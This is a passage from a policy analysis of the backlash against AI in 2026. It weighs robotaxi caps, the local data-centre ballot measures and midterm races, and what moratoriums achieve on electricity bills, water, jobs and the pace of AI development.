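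A rising cap on robotaxis would protect drivers best if it rose no faster than drivers left. Turnover in ride-hailing is high. Jonathan Hall and Alan Krueger found in an early study of Uber's data that only a little more than half of new drivers were still active a year later. If a city let robotaxis replace a tenth of ride-hailing trips a year, most of the lost work could fall on people who had not yet started driving. The cap would not protect newcomers who depend on such work because it is easy to get, many of them immigrants, so the city would also need to help them into other jobs.

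The right to organise would let drivers negotiate over how quickly the cap rises and how the fund pays out. On its own, it would give them less bargaining power every year as robotaxis spread, so they would need to bargain early, as Hollywood's writers did.

Safety rules can also address many of the remaining objections without requiring a human driver. Colorado legislators want the police to be able to ticket a car with no driver. They also want blind passengers to be able to find the car and wheelchair users to be able to board it, which human drivers sometimes help with. The Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2026) describes a federal bill that would make every operator report its mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. Researchers could then judge Waymo's rivals, and cities could admit or refuse each company based on its record.

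Long-distance truck drivers need a different arrangement, because many have spent decades in the job and a city cannot cap trucks on an interstate. Jeff Farrah, who heads the autonomous vehicle industry's trade association, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that anyone driving a truck today who wanted to retire as a truck driver would have the chance. Congress could hold companies to that promise by requiring any firm that replaces its drivers with autonomous trucks to offer them other work at the same pay, or to pay them until retirement age.

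## Data-centre moratoriums and the 2026 US elections

Data centres became the main target of AI's opponents partly because residents can stop them, whereas they have no vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model. A developer usually needs the council to rezone land, the utility to connect the building and officials to approve its water supply and generators. Many developers also ask for a tax break. Residents can object at each stage, and in states such as Ohio they can petition to write a limit into their city's charter.

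A data centre is also easier to picture than a chatbot's effect on the economy. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, says in Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026) that blocking these buildings gives people a tangible way to fight back against the industry. Before the issue became national, Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). They also wanted a say in whether anyone could build such a plant near them at all.

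Most opponents of data centres do not seem to be voting on AI itself. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% utility bills. People tend to write down only one reason, so these figures understate how many share each worry, but they suggest that opponents object mainly to living near a data centre.

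### Which complaints hold up

#### Electricity bills

A data centre can lower other customers' electricity bills or raise them. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, an average of $100 each. A data centre then buys another 2 million. If serving it costs the utility an extra $100 million a year, the average falls to about $92, because the new customer helps to pay for existing equipment. If serving it costs $400 million, because the utility has to build power stations, the average rises to about $117. At $200 million, the average stays at $100.

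Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024. But growing demand is more likely to raise prices as spare capacity runs out. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states including Ohio, Virginia and New Jersey, pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion, or 63%, of those payments for 2025–26. Customers across the region share that cost.

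The average Ohio electricity bill rose 34% between 2022 and 2026, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues, who write for More Perfect Union, a pro-labour media organisation. Data centres caused only part of that rise, because fuel prices, storm repairs and ageing wires also push bills up. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. A December 2024 study by its legislature's research commission found that they were paying their own costs so far, but that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. The complaint that data centres raise bills is strong where the grid is short of power.

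Regulators can also make data centres pay more of the cost without banning them. Since 2025, Ohio has required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Developers then cut their requests from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests that many had asked for power they might never need.

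#### Water, noise and air

The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, roughly a tenth of 1% of what public water systems supply. The complaint about water use is therefore weak nationally, though it can be serious locally. Google's data centres used 29% of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, in 2021. One of the Kansas measures that voters approved in November fits this evidence well. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes it as a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day.

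Noise affects fewer people but is hard for them to escape, because cooling fans run day and night. The Virginia study found that about a third of the state's data centres were near homes, and that their hum was constant but usually too quiet to damage hearing. Councils can deal with most of the noise by requiring data centres to be farther from houses.

A data centre's air pollution depends on whether it generates its own power. In Vineland, New Jersey, the state fined a developer $1.1 million after reporters found it running dozens of gas generators without permits, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. The developer says it does not need permits. Refusing to connect a data centre to the grid could increase this pollution if the company burns gas on site instead.

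#### Tax breaks and jobs

Supporters say data centres bring growth, jobs and a larger tax base, according to Scott's *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026). Data centres often do enlarge a town's tax base but not its state's, because many states exempt them from sales tax on their equipment, which they replace every few years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a subsidy-tracking group's projection that Texas's exemption will reach $3.3 billion. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) reports that Virginia's has reached about $1.9 billion and that the state Senate proposed ending it. The Virginia study estimated that the state got back 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gave up.

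But towns collect property tax from data centres, which supplied 31% of local revenue in one Virginia county. Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, told reporters that he lost sleep over the thought of having no development, not over the data centre, because the city's schools and roads needed the money. In April 2026, the city's voters still made future projects harder to approve (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*).

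The complaint that data centres create few permanent jobs is the best supported. In the Virginia study, a typical large data centre needed about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it opened, half of them contractors. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation expects $40 billion of investment in the state's data centres by 2030, but most of that money is for machines. In Indianapolis, a developer called DC BLOX has asked for about $113 million in tax breaks. If its data centre employed 50 people, the tax breaks would come to more than $2 million per permanent job.

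### What voters approved on 3 November

Published totals differ because trackers counted different things. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The figure of 47 covers the whole year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia had found at least 50 data-centre measures on 2026 ballots, and that by 4 November voters had decided 47 and favoured limits in 46. So six of the 47 came earlier in the year. One was a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that early returns in June had it heading for an easy win.

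Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) combines Ballotpedia's list with county records and local reporting. The tracker also counts advisory questions and votes on agreements with developers, which probably explains its slightly higher total.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Redbud's restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen uncounted | Free Press Journal |
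| 41 | Ballotpedia's local measures on 3 November; 40 results for limits | Bonatesta |
| 44 | Restrictive measures passed on 3 November, by Redbud's count | Fox 2 Detroit |
| 47 | All measures decided in 2026 by 4 November; 46 results for limits | Chen |

The first and third rows are consistent, since 33 measures plus about a dozen makes roughly 45. The industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Slade and colleagues describe "47 data center moratoriums", but that figure seems to mix the year's total with November's results, and most of the measures were not moratoriums.

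*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five full bans on data centres, three of them in Ohio, and 12 partial bans, so headlines saying that ten states voted to ban data centres go too far. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. The other 13 of the 40 results presumably came from places where voters rejected something that would have helped a project. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many measures apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or for a set period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects that are already approved. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also predicts that permitted projects in the state will go ahead. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under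 construction.

Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on data centres over 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote, and Perry, in the north-east of the state, approved restrictions with 87%. Across all the measures, about 77% of voters voted for limits. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

Only about 266,000 people voted on these measures, roughly one for every 400 who voted in the previous midterms. They also lived in towns where someone cared enough to organise a vote, since citizens initiated more than half of the measures. Yet their 77% opposition is close to the 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll who opposed a new data centre in their community. These towns seem to differ from others mainly in how much they cared about the issue, and less in which side they took.

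### Ohio, Texas and Georgia

Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio by 50% to 45.1%, after adverts called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, Husted had supported tax exemptions for data centres. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities. Democrats also took the state's governorship, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says hard-line positions on data centres were part of the winners' platforms in Ohio, Texas and Georgia.

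Gina Hinojosa became the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship since 1990. She defeated the Republican Greg Abbott, who had once promised to make Texas the centre of AI development but later announced that the state would stop issuing permits. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found Texas still issuing some permits, and that the state then shut down its automatic system. Hinojosa called Abbott's policy a pause "in name only". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better by changing sides earlier, but doubted that he would have won.

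Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had also called for a pause on data-centre construction, won Georgia's governorship, ending more than two decades of Republican control. Democrats also gained a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, which they will control for the first time since 1996. That result may matter more for electricity bills, because the commission regulates the state's main electricity company.

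| Race | Winner | Winner's position on data centres | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown | Called for a moratorium | Slade and colleagues |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa | Immediate state moratorium on approvals and construction | Slade and colleagues |
| Texas, Senate | James Talarico | End the state's sales-tax exemption | Ruddock |
| Georgia, governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Pause construction across the state | Ruddock |
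| Maine, governor | Hannah Pingree | Pause construction across the state | Ruddock |
| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | Local moratorium and federal regulation | Ruddock |
| Michigan, 7th district | Will Lawrence | Moratorium, and help for people who lose jobs to AI | Slade and colleagues |

### How many votes the issue moved

NBC's exit poll asked voters how much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress; 23% called the issue crucial and 33% called it a major factor. Reports differ on whether the question also covered AI. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres alone, while Free Press Journal relays a report that it covered "AI and data centers". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both use the phrase "AI data centers", which is probably closest to the actual wording because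 it would explain the other two versions. The networks have shared one exit poll in past elections, so the CBS and NBC figures may come from the same interviews. If the question mentioned AI, a voter worried about losing her job to a chatbot could have answered "major factor" without objecting to a local data centre.

The result also depends on asking about one issue by itself. When NBC asked voters in October for the most important issue facing the country, 3% chose AI data centres. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. The top choices were the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (39%) and healthcare (34%), and data centres were not among the leading issues. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration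 and the economy.

Christian Britschgi argues in *Reason* that anger about data centres is partly anger about prices, so some of it shows up in polls as concern about the cost of living. That is reasonable, although only a tenth of respondents to the August survey cited utility bills as their objection. He also points out that almost nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024.

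Several pieces of evidence appear to show that the issue won votes for Democrats, but each has another explanation:

- Opponents of data centres in the August survey preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. Voters who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.
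- Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published were "boosters" of AI. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats.
- Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The campaign group Climate Power released that poll, and a party can lead on an issue that changes few votes.

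Britschgi mentions contrary evidence that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. He suggests that Republicans had moved towards the same position, so the adverts no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have used these adverts most in the hardest races.

The national swing to the Democrats makes it difficult to tell how much data centres affected any single race. Brown lost Ohio's other Senate seat by less than four points in 2024, so his five-point win in 2026 took a swing of about nine points, in a year when Democrats won their biggest congressional majority in half a century. One might expect that result even if nobody had mentioned data centres. CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a local data centre voted for him, but so did younger voters, independents and people unhappy with the economy.

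New Jersey's 2nd district, which contains the Vineland data centre, is a stronger case. A developer had called the support of Jeff Van Drew, the Republican congressman, "critical" to the project, though Van Drew later withdrew it. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, a swing that is large even for 2026. To estimate how much of the swing came from the data centre, researchers would need to compare towns near Vineland with similar towns elsewhere in New Jersey. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute that ran the Ohio poll, warns against attributing candidates' defeats directly to data centres, because voters connect data centres with wider worries about costs.

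### What has happened since the election

The new governors and members of Congress cannot act on their promises until they take office in January. Hinojosa's promise matters most to the industry, because one research firm expects Texas to host roughly a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. Abbott's permits show that Hinojosa will have to control the agencies that issue them, and the Texas legislature may not want a long halt.

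Local officials have moved faster. In Indianapolis, a council committee voted 11–2 on 9 November to recommend rejecting tax breaks for a DC BLOX data centre, and the full council votes in December. Someone shot at a councilman's home there in April after the city backed a different data centre. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were also due to decide ballot measures in November. In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio is still collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against data centres over 25 megawatts. It needed 413,487 by 1 July to reach the November ballot, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026).

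Legislators in at least 11 states had proposed temporary bans on data-centre construction by May 2026. Maine's legislature passed one that would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it (MultiState, 2026). Her successor, Pingree, may sign the next one.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national data-centre moratorium that would last until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who ran on a federal moratorium. Those 47 would make up less than a tenth of Congress, and Trump could veto any moratorium that passed. After the election, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

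On 5 November OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and asked lawmakers to write rules for the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, denied that data centres had decided anything and called the election a referendum on Trump and his economy.

### Singapore's pause

Singapore has already tried a moratorium. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity, and resumed approvals in January 2022 with strict conditions. In 2023 it chose four proposals, totalling about 80 megawatts, partly for their energy efficiency.

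Much of the construction moved a few miles north to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and more than 1,000 in 2024, counting sites still in planning. By late 2024 a state committee was rejecting nearly 30% of applications because it was also worried about power and water.

Singapore's officials got most of what they wanted, since they kept control of the country's electricity and could choose among bidders when they allowed new data centres again. The region as a whole did not end up with less computing. Singapore's government acted without a popular campaign, and companies could build on cheap land in a willing neighbouring country, so an American state with no such neighbour might lose fewer projects.

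### What a moratorium does for each aim

Critics of local bans say that companies will build elsewhere, and analysts whom Reuters interviewed after the midterms thought that projects might move to other states. That would fully satisfy a family in Granville, Ohio, that wants quiet nights and open fields, but it would achieve nothing for a voter who fears superintelligence, because the data centre would still be built. Relocation can also be unfair, because companies may move to places with less money and less political organisation. Environmental campaigners in Memphis say this has already happened.

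A local ban does little to hold down electricity bills. If a company moves its data centre from one Ohio town to another, or to New Jersey, PJM still has to supply the same power and its customers still share much of the same cost, though the first town may avoid paying for a new power line. A moratorium across the grid region would help more, but it would also keep out companies willing to cover their own costs, and in the worked example above, such companies would have lowered everyone's bills. Rules like AEP Ohio's deal with the problem more directly.

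A local moratorium doesn't protect jobs either, because employers can use software that runs in another state and construction workers lose the project. A national halt could protect office workers slightly by keeping computing scarce and AI expensive, but employers would probably cut the least valuable uses first and keep the ones that replace salaries.

It is less clear whether a moratorium limits companies' power. National Law Review notes that new limits leave existing data centres with less competition and may let their owners charge higher rents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of those sites, so a halt could strengthen the companies that populists most distrust.

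The best reply is that permits are the public's only leverage, because a council can refuse a data centre while Congress is still arguing over AI law. OpenAI made its promises two days after the election, which is some evidence that refusals work, although Microsoft had made a similar promise in January. A voluntary promise is more reliable if a town writes it into the permit.

That argument favours conditional refusals over permanent ones. A town with a 180-day moratorium can use the time to demand that the developer pay for new power lines, reuse its water and build farther from houses. A permanent ban removes that bargaining power, though many residents do not mind because they do not want the building on any terms. A populist who wants power over the companies should prefer a temporary moratorium.

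The other reply is that scarce computing power slows the race towards dangerous AI. Suppose the leading companies' computing power doubles every six months. If a national moratorium held them to a single doubling in one year, they would end that year six months behind. The delay could be valuable if researchers used it to find better ways of controlling AI. But the companies could recover some of the time by moving chips from serving customers to training new models and by writing more efficient software, and foreign developers would not slow down.

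A moratorium on approvals would also be slow to have an effect, because companies will spend the next two or three years finishing projects that already have permits. It would therefore offer little to people who think humans could lose control of AI very soon. A halt that included sites under construction would work faster, but developers would sue to protect approvals they already hold.

One better reason for existential-risk campaigners to support permits is that a government approving every large data centre would know where the computing power is, and could make inspections or limits on training a condition of approval. Voters in November asked instead for limits on data centres' use of electricity, water and land. A state legislature would be better able than a town council to add conditions on training, since it could hire people who understand what the machines are doing.
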